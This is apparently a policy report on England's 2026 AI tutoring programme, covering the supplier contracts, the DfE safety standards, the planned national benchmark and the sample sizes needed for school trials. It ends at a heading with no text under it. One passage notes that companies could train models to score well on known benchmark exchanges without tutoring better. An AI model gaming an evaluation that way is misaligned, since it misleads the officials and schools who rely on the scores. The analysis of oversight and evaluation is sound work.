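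The digital curriculum was not ready when the companies bid. DSIT listed it among the elements of an excellent tutoring tool that no existing product combined, but described it as "to be published". In early July, i.AI's page still showed the work in "Discovery", the first phase of a government digital project. The companies may therefore spend much of their nine months designing tools around a curriculum format that could still change.

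If one company's AI tutor records over a year that a pupil struggles with ratio, the school could lose that information when it changes supplier. i.AI and the DfE are looking for a way to keep such data from being locked inside one company's product, and to give AI tools more complete information about each pupil. This would make switching easier, but more detailed records of children would also pass between more organisations. The DfE has promised that nobody will publish identifiable pupil data, and that companies will need parents' permission before they train AI models on pupils' work.

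### Eight companies or six?

DSIT announced eight winners on 16 June 2026, but Computer Weekly reported on 25 June that the government had selected six companies. A week after that report, i.AI's page still listed the number as eight. The lists below combine the Computer Weekly article with Kenney's reports on the awards.

| Company | Won in June | Among the six on 25 June | On the list in July |
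|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flint | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No |
| Learn Anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medly AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA Consulting | No | No | Yes |
| Pearson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero Gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The six were almost certainly the winners based in Britain. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, presented the awards as support for British industry and stressed that "the six organisations we are backing today are based here at home". The two missing names are Google and Flint. Google's departure can't explain the difference, because Flint has kept its contract. No official seems to have explained the difference.

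The companies vary widely. Pearson, a large publisher that also runs GCSE exams, is working with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. ElevenLabs is best known for computer-generated speech. Eedi teaches maths and has already tested a supervised AI tutor with Google DeepMind. It is unclear which existing product PA Consulting is bringing to the programme, and the company did not respond when Kenney asked for comment.

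According to The Next Web, two former NHS doctors founded Medly AI, whose software marks answers to exam questions and explains in conversation where pupils lost marks. Medly says that 74% of its users improved by at least one grade in the summer 2025 GCSEs. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a survey of the company's own users with no comparison group, and many pupils improve between mock and real exams without any software. In a more careful study, three Medly staff took 32,534 GCSE answers that two examiners had each marked, and found that leading AI models agreed with the examiners at least as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. But they tested general-purpose models rather than Medly's own marking system, and accurate marking is only part of tutoring. Medly has also completed a randomised trial with more than 1,000 pupils in lower-attaining schools. The results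 would be much more informative, but the company had not published them by August 2026.

### Testing and the change of government

It is not clear whether pupils have begun to test the tools. In April the government planned for teacher-supervised testing to start in the summer of 2026. DSIT published the contract details only on 3 July, about three weeks before most schools in England closed for the holidays, leaving little time for classroom work before September. Neither the procurement notices nor i.AI's page confirms any testing, and no announcement that it had started had been found by mid-September.

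Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and dissolved DSIT, which had awarded the contracts. Kenney reported that it was unclear whether the DfE would now run the whole programme or share it with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It was also unclear how far Kanishka Narayan, who joined the cabinet as minister for AI, would be involved.

Lucy Powell became education secretary the same month and first took Commons questions in that role on 14 September (Whittaker, 2026, *Powell's first education questions*). Neither Powell nor Narayan is known to have said whether the promise to have tools in schools by the end of 2027 still stands. The contracts run until March, so the new ministers did not need to decide straight away, but they will have to when they choose whether to pay for the next stage.

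### Objections from tutors and teachers

The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, asked the government in June to consult it before any wide rollout. Its main worry was that pupils would use the tools without an adult watching. In *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, Kenney reports that its vice-president, Carl Morris, objected that teachers may help design a tool but still be absent when a child uses it. John Nichols, the president, pointed out that one teacher could not closely check every exchange, and asked what would happen if a child told the software about abuse or another danger.

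A simple calculation supports Nichols. If 30 pupils each exchange 20 messages with a tutor during a lesson, the teacher has 600 messages to read, which would take 50 minutes at five seconds each. A teacher in an ordinary classroom can therefore supervise only if the software alerts them to worrying messages and summarises the rest. Having a human approve every message would require the school or the company to pay for extra staff.

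The DfE says the tools will complement teachers. Susan Acland-Hood, its most senior civil servant, told MPs on the education committee that human connection "remains spectacularly important" and that the department did not want rows of pupils working at screens. She said the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". This addresses the fear that software will replace teachers, but it makes oversight harder, because no teacher is present when a pupil does homework. It is also hard to reconcile with the April announcement, in which the government asked for "classroom ready" tools and promised supervised testing. i.AI's page covers uses both inside and outside the classroom. Homework use would also be difficult for some disadvantaged pupils, who have no suitable device at home.

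The association also thought tutors should help design the tools, because they know one-to-one teaching better than classroom teachers do. Its members sell the service that the software is meant to imitate, so it has a commercial interest in being consulted, but the point is reasonable. The programme required companies to work with schools but not with tutors. The association's request for small-scale tests before a national rollout is closer to what the government is already doing with its partner schools.

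Teachers were sceptical too. Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports that 14% of National Education Union members surveyed in English state schools supported the AI tutoring policy, 49% opposed it and 36% had no opinion. Of the teachers surveyed, 76% used AI tools in their own work, so general hostility to AI can't be the whole explanation. Opponents thought that disadvantaged pupils needed contact with people, feared damage to their relationships with pupils and suspected the government of looking for a cheap alternative to funding schools properly. The government had not yet chosen any companies, so respondents were judging the idea rather than a particular product.

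School managers and advisers who already work with AI were more positive, but with conditions. Libby Hills, a former head teacher who founded Ed Technical, said that AI could give instant feedback on a scale that people find hard to match, and that it should work alongside human tutors. Hills also warned of a "huge distinction" between a lightly rebranded ChatGPT and a product carefully designed for learning. Katie Sharp, director of education at the Great Schools Trust, saw a risk that pupils would use the tools passively or come to depend on them. Sharp thought the government would do better to help schools and trusts build and share their own tools, based on the lessons they already teach, than to rely on a single national model.

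Acland-Hood told the committee that the department would evaluate the products carefully, and said of the idea, "If it does not work, we will not do it". The government has not said what result would count as failure. At the end of the pilot, the companies will report on how their own tools affected pupils and teachers, and they have a reason to present the results favourably.

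## The safety standards and the national benchmark

Every tool in the Pioneer Programme must meet the DfE's safety standards, and i.AI is building a national benchmark to test the language models inside such tools. So far, companies mostly declare for themselves that their tools meet the standards, and the benchmark was still at an early stage in July 2026.

The Department for Education published the first version of the standards, *Generative AI* (2025), on 22 January 2025. The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The standards are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges in England, and have no legal force of their own.

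A company that builds its tutor on somebody else's language model is still responsible for the tutor. It must state what the product is for and which pupils should use it, and support any claims about the product's impact with "robust and transparent evidence". The DfE doesn't say whether a survey of a company's own users, like the one behind Medly's 74%, would count.

### Filtering, monitoring, security and testing

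A tutoring tool must stop pupils from finding or generating harmful content throughout a conversation, whether they use a school laptop or their own phone. Its filter has to handle misspellings, images and other languages, and adjust to the pupil's age and needs and to the context. For example, it should let a class reading Macbeth discuss murder, but pupils shouldn't be able to get around it just by mentioning the play.

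The monitoring standard requires the tool to record what pupils type and its replies, and to alert staff if a pupil looks for harmful content or writes something that suggests they are in danger. Before switching the tool on, a school has to enter contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The most serious alerts go to that person. This partly answers John Nichols's question about a child who tells the software about abuse.

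However, the DfE sets no limit on how many such messages a tool may miss or how many false alarms it may raise. If 300 pupils at a school each send 20 messages a day, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 messages would give staff six to check every day. At one per 100, staff would have 60 to check and would probably start to skim them.

For security, the tool must resist jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing something its rules forbid. It also needs secure logins and different levels of access for different users. The company must test each new version or model before releasing it.

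The design and testing standard calls for "sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users, including children if the product is for them. The DfE doesn't define "sufficient", so a company could test its tutor on 50 pupils or 5,000 and make the same declaration. The governance standard also requires companies to carry out a risk assessment, set up a formal complaints procedure and make their safety policies available.

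### When a pupil asks for the answer

The section on cognitive development has the most direct effect on how a tutor teaches. It covers cognitive offloading, which is when pupils let a tool do the thinking that a task was meant to make them do. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, argued that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before they get help, so AI must "encourage, not spoon feed".

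Suppose a Year 10 pupil pastes in a physics question and asks for the answer. A car with a mass of 1,200 kg accelerates from rest to 20 m/s in 8 seconds, and the pupil has to find the resultant force. This reply would fail the standard:

> The acceleration is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 m/s², so the force is 1,200 × 2.5 = 3,000 N.

The physics is correct and the explanation is clear, but the pupil has done none of the work. This reply would meet the standard:

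> There are two steps here, and the force comes second. What can you work out first from the change in speed and the time? Can you write down the equation you would use?

If the pupil then writes 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, the tool can explain that acceleration is the change in speed each second and ask which number to divide by which. It may show the full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should record that the pupil asked for the answer outright, because teachers are supposed to get reports on how often pupils try to offload their thinking and how often the tool lets them. If the product has another mode that gives full answers more freely, such as a writing aid, the company must make switching to it harder or require a teacher's approval.

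A tool that worked through the same problem for a different car would normally fail too, because the DfE doesn't want tools to give complete worked examples by default. This may be too strict for beginners, who often learn well from studying a full solution before trying a question themselves. The DfE allows exceptions but names only one, which is reviewing prior knowledge.

A test for a "genuine" attempt is also hard to program. If the tool accepts any number, a pupil can type 7, then 12, and get the solution. But a pupil who is really stuck may give up if the tool demands more, or ask a general chatbot that answers at once.

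The DfE wrote these rules on limited evidence, although an experiment in Turkish schools had already raised concerns. Kenney (2026) reports in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* that the EEF opened a fund in June 2026 to fill an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects the way pupils learn. The DfE calls its rules a minimum and says it may change them as research comes in. Companies must have experts monitor how their tools affect children's development, and publish a plan setting out what they will measure and when they will review it.

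### Attachment, distress and flattery

An AI tutor must not pose as a person. To protect pupils' emotional and social development, the DfE wants companies to avoid human-like names and avatars and sentences such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role play, so a French tutor could still play a waiter. The tutor must not try to form a personal relationship with the pupil or invite conversation about private feelings. Phillipson said that AI which imitates human social cues can lead children to trust it too much and tell it too much.

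The tool must also have time limits, including a hard limit that ends the session and that only staff can reset. The DfE doesn't specify how long a session may last, so a company has to choose a limit that prevents excessive use but leaves enough time for practice. The studies of human tutoring suggest sessions of about half an hour, several times a week.

The tool must not encourage pupils to talk about their feelings, but it must detect signs of distress. The mental health standard lists these signs, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and a sudden rise in use at night. Depending on how serious the signs are, the tool should suggest sources of support or alert the safeguarding lead. It must always direct the pupil to human help, and the company must publish its crisis protocol. The DfE leaves schools and suppliers to agree how quickly serious alerts are sent,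 but doesn't say how quickly anyone must read them, so an alert sent at 11 p.m. may not be read until morning.

The manipulation standard applies to tools for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out flattery, unjustified confidence, peer pressure and motivating people through guilt or fear. The rule on confidence may be the hardest to meet, because language models can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A completion badge is acceptable, but a warning that a pupil is about to lose a 30-day streak probably isn't, since the DfE bans threats of loss. Ministers are also worried about companies using game-like features to increase screen time, according to *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026), an article in the education magazine Tes.

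### Pupils' data and pupils' work

The standards have separate rules for personal data and for the work pupils produce. Personal data includes anything that can be linked to a particular pupil, such as a name attached to a list of wrong answers. The company must regularly explain, in language children can understand, what data it collects, why, and where it processes it. It must also assess the risks to pupils' privacy during development and for as long as the tool is in use.

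A company may use personal data for commercial purposes, including training AI models, only if it has a lawful basis. The DfE cites the view of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, that the likely basis for AI products used by children is "legitimate interest", meaning the company has a good reason to use the data and the child's interests don't outweigh it. This basis doesn't require consent, so under this rule alone a company might never have to ask parents.

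The rule on pupils' work is stricter because it is based on copyright. A pupil who writes an original essay owns the copyright in it, and a company needs the owner's permission to collect, store or share the essay for commercial purposes, including training a model or improving a product. If the pupil is under 18, a parent or guardian must give permission. The company would still need permission if it removed the pupil's name, because the copyright remains. For a worksheet that a teacher wrote at work, permission would usually have to come from the teacher's employer.

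The Department for Education has promised that companies will need parents' permission to train AI on pupils' work. This could protect more than copyright does, because "pupil work" could include a list of maths answers too short to count as an original work. The department has also promised that nobody will publish identifiable pupil data. That promise doesn't cover data that a school passes privately to a company or to the government, though data protection law still limits such sharing.

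The ban on using pupils' work to improve products could be awkward for the Pioneer companies, which have to refine their tools by watching pupils use them. A company probably wouldn't need parents' permission to count how many hints pupils need, but it would need permission to keep pupils' essays and use them to improve its feedback.

### Who checks

The DfE doesn't describe any inspection or test of whether products meet its standards, and companies declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI software to teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. It mentioned that two of its executives had helped the DfE develop the standards. Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, made a similar declaration for Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials. Both may be right, but schools have no independent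 results to check these claims against. Tim Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the four new sections.

Regulators and courts can enforce some of the same requirements where they overlap with the law.

| Standard | Who can enforce related law |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Ofcom, the online safety regulator, for some tools |
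| Monitoring, security and privacy | The ICO, where personal data is involved |
| Intellectual property | The courts, if the copyright owner sues |
| Design and testing | The ICO on data protection, the courts on discrimination |
| Governance | The ICO, for complaints about data |
| Cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health | The DfE names no related law |
| Manipulation | The ICO, if the design pushes children to give up data |

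Ofcom's role may be small. According to the DfE, the Online Safety Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. A tutor that talks to one pupil at a time and doesn't search the web would do neither. No regulator enforces the rule that matters most for learning, which is the one against handing over answers.

The government may introduce a certification scheme for ed tech products. In October, Kenney (2026) reported in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* that it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. In a November consultation, the DfE proposed to run the scheme itself and certify products that meet safety requirements, and said it could make participation compulsory if too few companies joined, according to Lucas (2026) in *Ed tech certification scheme*. The proposal followed an ICO report that found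 recurring gaps in compliance. The proposed scheme covers AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

Certification would give schools stronger evidence that a tool is safe than the company's own claim. But the DfE would then be judging the safety of tools that it has promised to make available by the end of 2027, and it could come under pressure to approve them in time. It would also have to turn words such as "sufficient" and "genuine" into tests that a product can pass or fail. AIEOU, an Oxford University group, is collecting examples that could help with this. Its *Call for Submissions* asks for imagined AI products that meet the standards, clearly fail them or are difficult to judge.

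### How the national benchmark works

i.AI calls its project the Sovereign Benchmark. Teachers write example classroom exchanges and the criteria for scoring an AI model's replies to them. Some exchanges are about teaching and others about pupils' safety. i.AI also wants to use the benchmark to assess new models quickly.

Booth's *Randstad returns* reports that the government hired the recruitment company Randstad to find hundreds of teachers for this work, under a two-month contract worth £900,000. If Randstad finds 300, that is £3,000 per teacher, including the company's fee. The government had dropped Randstad from running the National Tutoring Programme in 2022 after a troubled year. The government didn't say how Randstad would choose the teachers, whose judgement will decide what counts as a good reply.

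The physics question could be one of the exchanges. In a hypothetical scoring scheme, a reply would earn one point each for correct physics, withholding the final answer, asking a question the pupil can act on and avoiding empty praise. The reply that gave the answer would score two out of four, and the one that asked for the first step would score four. In another exchange, a pupil might say during a lesson on fractions that they are afraid to go home. Any reply that offered to keep this secret should fail, even if it explained fractions well.

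In *AI Classroom Tutors*, i.AI says the benchmark will ensure that models meet minimum standards before schools try out the tools built on them, but gives no pass marks. Safety needs its own minimum, because a model could pass overall by doing well on 95 exchanges out of 100 and still fail all five that involved a child in danger.

The benchmark may also come too late for the first tests. The government wanted pupils to begin testing tools in the summer of 2026, but in early July the benchmark, like the digital curriculum, was still in the "Discovery" phase.

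Ministers and i.AI have described the benchmark's purpose differently. In January the Department for Education said that benchmarks would let parents and teachers "be confident" that AI tools for pupils were high quality, reliable and safe. i.AI says that "at this stage" it does not intend the benchmarks to tell schools which tools are suitable. Schools may get that guidance later, but for now the benchmark is mainly for developers and officials.

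i.AI's caution makes sense because a model is only one part of a tutoring tool. The company adds its own instructions, filters, lesson material and screen design. A model that readily gives away answers may behave well under strict instructions, and a model with a high score may do badly in a poorly designed product. Many of the safety standards also concern things that no sample reply can reveal, such as whether an alert reaches the right member of staff or a session ends on time. To check those, someone has to test the finished product.

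A smaller contract has a confusingly similar name. In August 2026 the DfE awarded £300,000 for what Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) described as national standards on how teachers should use AI and other technology. This is very probably the contract advertised in the DfE's *Developing a Digital and Data Skills Pathway* (2026), which covers the skills school staff need. The content was due around the turn of the year, according to an earlier DfE notice with the same title. Those standards could help a teacher decide when to use an AI tutor, but they won't test the tutor. The contract is separate from the £300,000 that each Pioneer company receives.

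### Why a good score does not show that pupils learn

The benchmark measures the quality of replies, but a pupil can learn nothing from an excellent reply. The pupil might guess until the solution appears, or follow every hint and still be unable to solve a similar question a week later. Some pupils will hardly use the tool. Teachers can judge whether a hint looks helpful, but finding out whether it helped requires a controlled trial that ends with a test taken without the tool.

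If companies can see the exchanges, they can also train their models to score well on them without making the models better tutors. i.AI could keep some exchanges secret, but companies would then find it harder to learn from their mistakes. If one model scores 90% and another 75%, the first model's replies met more of the teachers' criteria, but the gap doesn't show whether pupils would learn more from that model, or how much more.

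A benchmark is still useful as a quick check before and after a trial. A trial can take a school year, and the company may have replaced the model the pupils used by the time the results arrive. Running the same exchanges on both models could show within hours whether the new one gives away more answers or handles a worrying message less well, which would be a reason to hold it back. If it does neither, the trial's result may still apply to the new model, but only another test with pupils could confirm that.

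## The EdTech Testbed and what a school trial must show

The government plans to run controlled trials through the EdTech Testbed, a four-year, £23 million scheme in which more than 1,000 schools and colleges in England will try out AI and other technology. A trial of a single tutoring tool would need about 250 schools to reliably detect a gain of between one and two months' progress. Its results would almost certainly arrive after the end of 2027.

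### Two stages of testing

The Testbed began as a small pilot, which the UK government says it launched in May 2025. The pandemic had disrupted an earlier testbed that the DfE set up with the innovation charity Nesta, according to Nesta's *EdTech Innovation Testbed*. Phillipson announced the expansion of the 2025 pilot in January 2026. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *£23m expansion of school edtech and AI pilot* that the expansion was due to start that September and that it was unclear how many schools had taken part in the pilot. A Department for Education (2026) notice to suppliers gives 2029-30 as the last financial year.

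The DfE runs the programme with the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), whose *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes two stages. In the first, a research organisation hired by the DfE carries out up to 100 rapid evaluations, and the EEF advises on methods. In the second, the EEF spends £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials, or other robust evaluations, of the most promising tools from the first.

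Schools and companies volunteer for the Testbed. In the summer of 2025 the DfE asked schools and colleges to register and list the technology they already used, and asked companies to describe their products. By January 2026 it had received more than 280 expressions of interest from the industry. If all the places went to those applicants, just over a third would get a rapid evaluation and about one in 20 would get a large trial. As with the Pioneer partner schools, results from volunteers may not apply to more reluctant schools.

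The Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025), a scoping report by a government research unit called the Open Innovation Team, puts a typical pilot evaluation at around 25 schools or colleges. Testing a hundred products at that scale would need 2,500 schools if each tested only one. With about 1,000 schools, each would have to test two or three products on average, or the evaluations would have to be much smaller.

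i.AI plans to test the tutoring tools partly through the Testbed, but *AI Classroom Tutors* doesn't specify whether the eight Pioneer tools will start with a rapid evaluation or go straight to a large trial. Under the EEF's design they would have to show promise in the first stage before they reached the second.

### What the Testbed measures

The DfE wants evidence on teachers' workload, pupils' learning and the inclusion of all children, especially those with special educational needs. The Open Innovation Team advised it to start with workload, particularly with marking and feedback tools. Schools would have only six to 12 weeks with a product in the first studies, and the team thought reliable evidence on attainment would be extremely difficult to get in that time. Teachers, however, can report within weeks whether they spend less time marking.

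To measure workload, researchers would survey teachers about their total hours and the time they spend on particular tasks, because a tool might speed up marking but slow down lesson planning. To measure inclusion, they could ask pupils whether they feel they belong at school, and look at attendance. For learning, the team suggested national exams or the tests schools already set.

Neither suits a trial of the AI tutors very well. Pupils in Years 9 and 10 don't normally sit national exams, and two schools' end-of-year maths papers may differ too much to compare. A proper trial would need pupils at every school to take the same test without using the AI tutor.

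Rapid evaluations of the kind the team describes also have no control group, so they can't show how much a tool adds to pupils' learning, and neither can the Pioneer design work.

An earlier DfE technology scheme, costing £850,000, shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Schools Week reported that schools receiving support saw their scores rise in all five areas the scheme covered, including teacher workload and recovery from the pandemic. But in most of the areas, schools that got help improved less than schools that didn't get help with the same thing, so the rise in scores was no evidence that the support worked. The results don't prove that it was useless either, because the scores were based on 296 survey responses and nobody had randomised the support.

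### What companies can show already

A separate pilot, the EdTech Evidence Board, examined evidence that companies already had. The DfE paid for it and the Chartered College of Teaching, the professional body for teachers, ran it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, a small number of companies submitted portfolios of evidence, and trained reviewers judged them against criteria, according to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026). Seven board members were appointed to ratify the reviewers' decisions, according to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*.

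*Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reported in September that the pilot had found companies' evidence often "fragmented" and not aligned with what schools and colleges need. Many companies made claims about their products, but most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate".

A lack of usable evidence does not mean a product failed, since trials are expensive and a company's customers may never have asked for one. The pilot was too small to measure how common the problem is across the market. But companies with the least evidence are unlikely to agree to let outsiders inspect it, so those outside the pilot may well have less.

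American companies seem to have the same problem. Apfel reported in *Study* that EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, looked at 10 suppliers that had added AI features. Only one had third-party evidence that the features improved results.

The *Edtech Evidence Board Project* says the Chartered College of Teaching intends the criteria eventually to define the standard a product must meet for the board to recognise it. That could help schools ignore weak claims, including those in the Pioneer companies' reports on their own tools. But the board can only judge existing evidence, and most of the evidence needed on AI tutors has not yet been produced.

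### How many schools a trial needs

Researchers could randomise individual pupils, but then pupils with the tool would sit beside pupils without it. The pupils might share hints, or their teacher might use the tool's reports to reteach a topic to the whole class. The control group would then benefit too, and the tool would look less effective than it is. Randomising whole schools avoids most of this but requires a much bigger trial.

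Suppose half the schools get the tool, half carry on as usual, and 100 pupils in each school sit the test. Scores are scaled to have a total variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so effects are in standard deviations. Assume that 15% of the variance comes from differences between schools' average scores, and that pupils' earlier scores explain half the variance both between and within schools.

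Adjusting for earlier scores leaves a variance of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 between schools and 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 among pupils in the same school. Averaging over 100 pupils shrinks only the second part, so the variance of one school's average is:

0.075 + (0.425 ÷ 100) = 0.07925

With J schools in total, each group contains J ÷ 2. The variance of the difference between the two groups' averages is therefore:

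2 × 0.07925 ÷ (J ÷ 2) = 0.317 ÷ J

Its square root is the standard error, the typical error from chance. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the tool really has the effect they are looking for, four out of five such trials would detect it. With the conventional 5% significance test, the effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 to get there four times out of five. This gives:

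effect = 2.8 × √(0.317 ÷ J)

J = 2.8² × 0.317 ÷ effect² = 2.485 ÷ effect²

For an effect of 0.2 SD, J is 2.485 ÷ 0.04, or about 62 schools with 6,200 pupils. For half that effect, 0.1 SD, it is four times as large, at 2.485 ÷ 0.01, or about 250 schools with 25,000 pupils.

Testing more pupils in each school barely helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between schools. Even with 200 pupils per school, a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.1 SD would need about 240 schools. A better test at the start helps far more, since the trial would need only about 150 schools if earlier scores explained 70% of the variance instead of half. Randomising individual pupils would cut the total to roughly 1,600 pupils, if researchers could keep the two groups apart. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial of about that size, with 1,525 pupils in 10 schools. That would be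 far too few schools if the company randomised whole schools.

A trial needs more schools if some pupils don't use the tool. If a tool raises scores by 0.2 SD among pupils who use it, but only half the pupils in the tool group do, the average effect falls to 0.1 SD and the trial needs 250 schools instead of 62. The trial also needs more schools if pupils in the control schools get similar help from ChatGPT at home, because this reduces the difference between the groups. The scoping report warned that control groups might use a product anyway if it was close to the consumer market.

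A trial that is too small can also lead officials to drop a useful tool. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, a trial with 62 schools has only about a three in ten chance of detecting it, so a result of "no significant effect" would be little evidence against the tool. The estimate would have to be at least 0.14 SD to be significant, so any trial that did find a significant benefit would overstate it.

### Disadvantaged pupils need their own calculation

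Ministers justify the plan by its benefits for pupils on free school meals, but an average for all pupils can hide the effect on this group. A tool could raise the average by helping confident pupils who already have a quiet room and a laptop. Existing research is little help. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* describes a study of 56 research reviews on classroom technology, almost none of which explored differences by socio-economic background.

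If 25 of the 100 pupils tested in each school are eligible for free school meals, the variance of their average is 0.075 + (0.425 ÷ 25) = 0.092. Replacing 0.07925 with this gives the right-hand column below.

| True effect | Schools needed, all pupils | Schools needed, disadvantaged pupils only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 SD, about five months' progress | 16 | 18 |
| 0.2 SD | 62 | 72 |
| 0.1 SD | 250 | 290 |
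| 0.07 SD, typical of the better NTP results | 510 | 590 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of schools needed when that number is very small, so a trial designed to detect 0.4 SD should have a few more than 16. The right-hand column is calculated for 25 disadvantaged pupils per school, assuming their scores vary as much as everyone else's. With only 10 per school, detecting 0.1 SD would take nearly 370 schools.

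Showing that disadvantaged pupils benefit does not show that the gap narrows. Suppose a tool raises their scores by 0.15 SD and their classmates' by 0.10 SD, narrowing the gap by 0.05 SD. Both groups attend the same schools, so differences between schools largely cancel out when researchers compare the two groups. Even so, detecting such a small difference would take about 285 schools, and more if the tool's effect on the gap varied between schools. Before recruiting schools, researchers need to choose which of these questions the trial will answer.

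### What the money buys

The Open Innovation Team's rule of thumb was 50 to 70 schools or colleges in each group. Under the assumptions above, a trial with 100 to 140 schools could detect an effect as small as 0.13 to 0.16 SD, or roughly two months' progress. That is enough to detect a tool that comes near the five months ministers cite for human tutors, but not one that works about as well as the National Tutoring Programme did.

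The same scoping report estimated that about £1 million would pay for 100 to 200 schools and could realistically test only one tool. The EEF's £7 million, split evenly among 15 trials, is about £467,000 each. At that rate of £5,000 to £10,000 a school, each trial would have 47 to 93 schools and could detect effects of 0.16 to 0.23 SD. The EEF doesn't have to run all 15, and the same money would pay for about three to five trials of 250 schools. A few large trials of AI tutors would be more useful than many small ones, because the gains are more likely to be moderate than spectacular.

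Testing each of the eight Pioneer tools in a separate trial of 250 schools would take 2,000 schools, more than half the state secondary schools in England. Researchers could reduce that number by comparing several tools with one control group, or by testing only the best two or three.

A cheaper option in the scoping report is a matched comparison, in which every volunteer school gets a tool and researchers pick similar schools from official records as the control group. This saves on recruitment, but matching can't account for things the records don't contain, such as good leadership. The same problem weakened the evaluations of the National Tutoring Programme. Researchers can also only compare results that are in the records. There are no national test scores for Years 9 and 10, so they would have to wait for those pupils to take their GCSEs.

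### Results after the deadline

The Pioneer contracts end in March 2027. If the tools are ready by then, researchers could recruit schools in the spring and summer, test pupils in September and test them again in June 2028. If the analysis took several months, the results would be ready around the end of 2028, a year after schools are supposed to have the tools.

A trial lasting only the autumn term of 2027 would still report in 2028. To get results before the deadline, researchers would have to run the trial by the summer term of 2027, using tools that had only just left development. Pupils would use the tools for about 12 weeks, which the DfE's advisers considered too short a period for measuring attainment. Trials with outcomes that are much easier to measure also take months. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* gives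 January to the end of May 2027 as the fieldwork period for its study of lesson planning.

Rapid evaluations can often fit into one term, so ministers should have some by the end of 2027. Ministers will probably have to base their decision on wider use on login data, teachers' opinions, the companies' own reports and any published trials of earlier versions. The Testbed runs long enough to produce proper trials later, but many schools may already have chosen a tool by then.

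### Does the plan assume success?

Ben Williamson complains that the plan runs from prototype to pilot to national use without wider public debate. In a passage that Downes quotes, he calls national scaling of a standard model "the anticipated outcome". That would make these trials steps towards adoption more than tests that might stop it.

Phillipson's language gives this some support. Announcing the Testbed's expansion when she was education secretary, she looked forward to "the cream of education tech and AI rising to the top", so that the government could spread it "far and wide", Chantler-Hicks reported. She was assuming that some products would be good enough to spread. The fixed date is stronger evidence for Williamson's view, since the government promised tools by the end of 2027 before any company had a contract.

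The government says that only tools that work will go further. In January the Department for Education said that evidence from the trials would inform wider use, and in April it limited its promise to "successful tools". Acland-Hood gave MPs a similar assurance. These commitments contradict the claim that adoption is certain, but their strength depends on the definition of success, which is still missing.

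The scoping report advised evaluators to set clear criteria for success in advance. For the tutoring tools, these could include the smallest effect worth paying for and a separate result for disadvantaged pupils. The criteria would also have to allow for chance. If none of the eight tools had any effect and researchers tested each in its own trial, there would still be an 18% chance that pupils using at least one of them did significantly better than their control group. A second trial of the apparent winner would guard against such a false positive.

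None of this answers the complaint about public debate. The education researcher Leaton Gray (2026) makes a related objection in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession*, and also put it to the Commons education committee in October. The objection is that product trials test whether AI improves chosen outcomes, when the more important question may be how children develop once they no longer have to do certain things for themselves.

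Researchers can answer part of that with trials. They could test pupils without the tool a year later, or check whether pupils give up sooner on hard problems. Trials can't settle how much of a child's education should take place with a machine, even if the machine raises test scores. Parliament could debate that question while the trials run, and the late results leave time for it if ministers are willing to move the date.

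## The Eedi and Google DeepMind trials of a supervised AI tutor

Eedi, one of the eight Pioneer companies, tested an AI maths tutor with Google DeepMind in five UK schools in 2025. Pupils did at least as well with the AI tutor as with human tutors, but a qualified teacher read every message before pupils saw it, and the researchers measured results only up to the next topic on the same day. Eedi has since run a larger trial. A third trial, which measures effects on pupils from low-income families, runs until June 2027.

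### How Eedi works

Eedi has a library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice maths questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones that match common misconceptions. For the question 1/2 + 1/3, one option might be 2/5, which a pupil gets by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. A pupil who picks it probably needs help with common denominators. However, a pupil who guesses can pick an answer that matches a misconception they don't have.

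In the 2025 trial, pupils worked through a sequence of five units, each building on the last. A pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and tried it again. After a second wrong answer, the pupil had up to two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The pupil moved on to the next unit after the first right answer or the fourth wrong one.

The AI tutor is much more restricted than a general chatbot. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, it starts only after a wrong answer, deals only with the misconception behind that answer, and stops when the pupil has understood or isn't making progress. It asks guiding questions and doesn't give the answer. Pupils can't send it screenshots of their homework. Eedi chose these limits to prevent cognitive offloading.

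### One pupil's exchange

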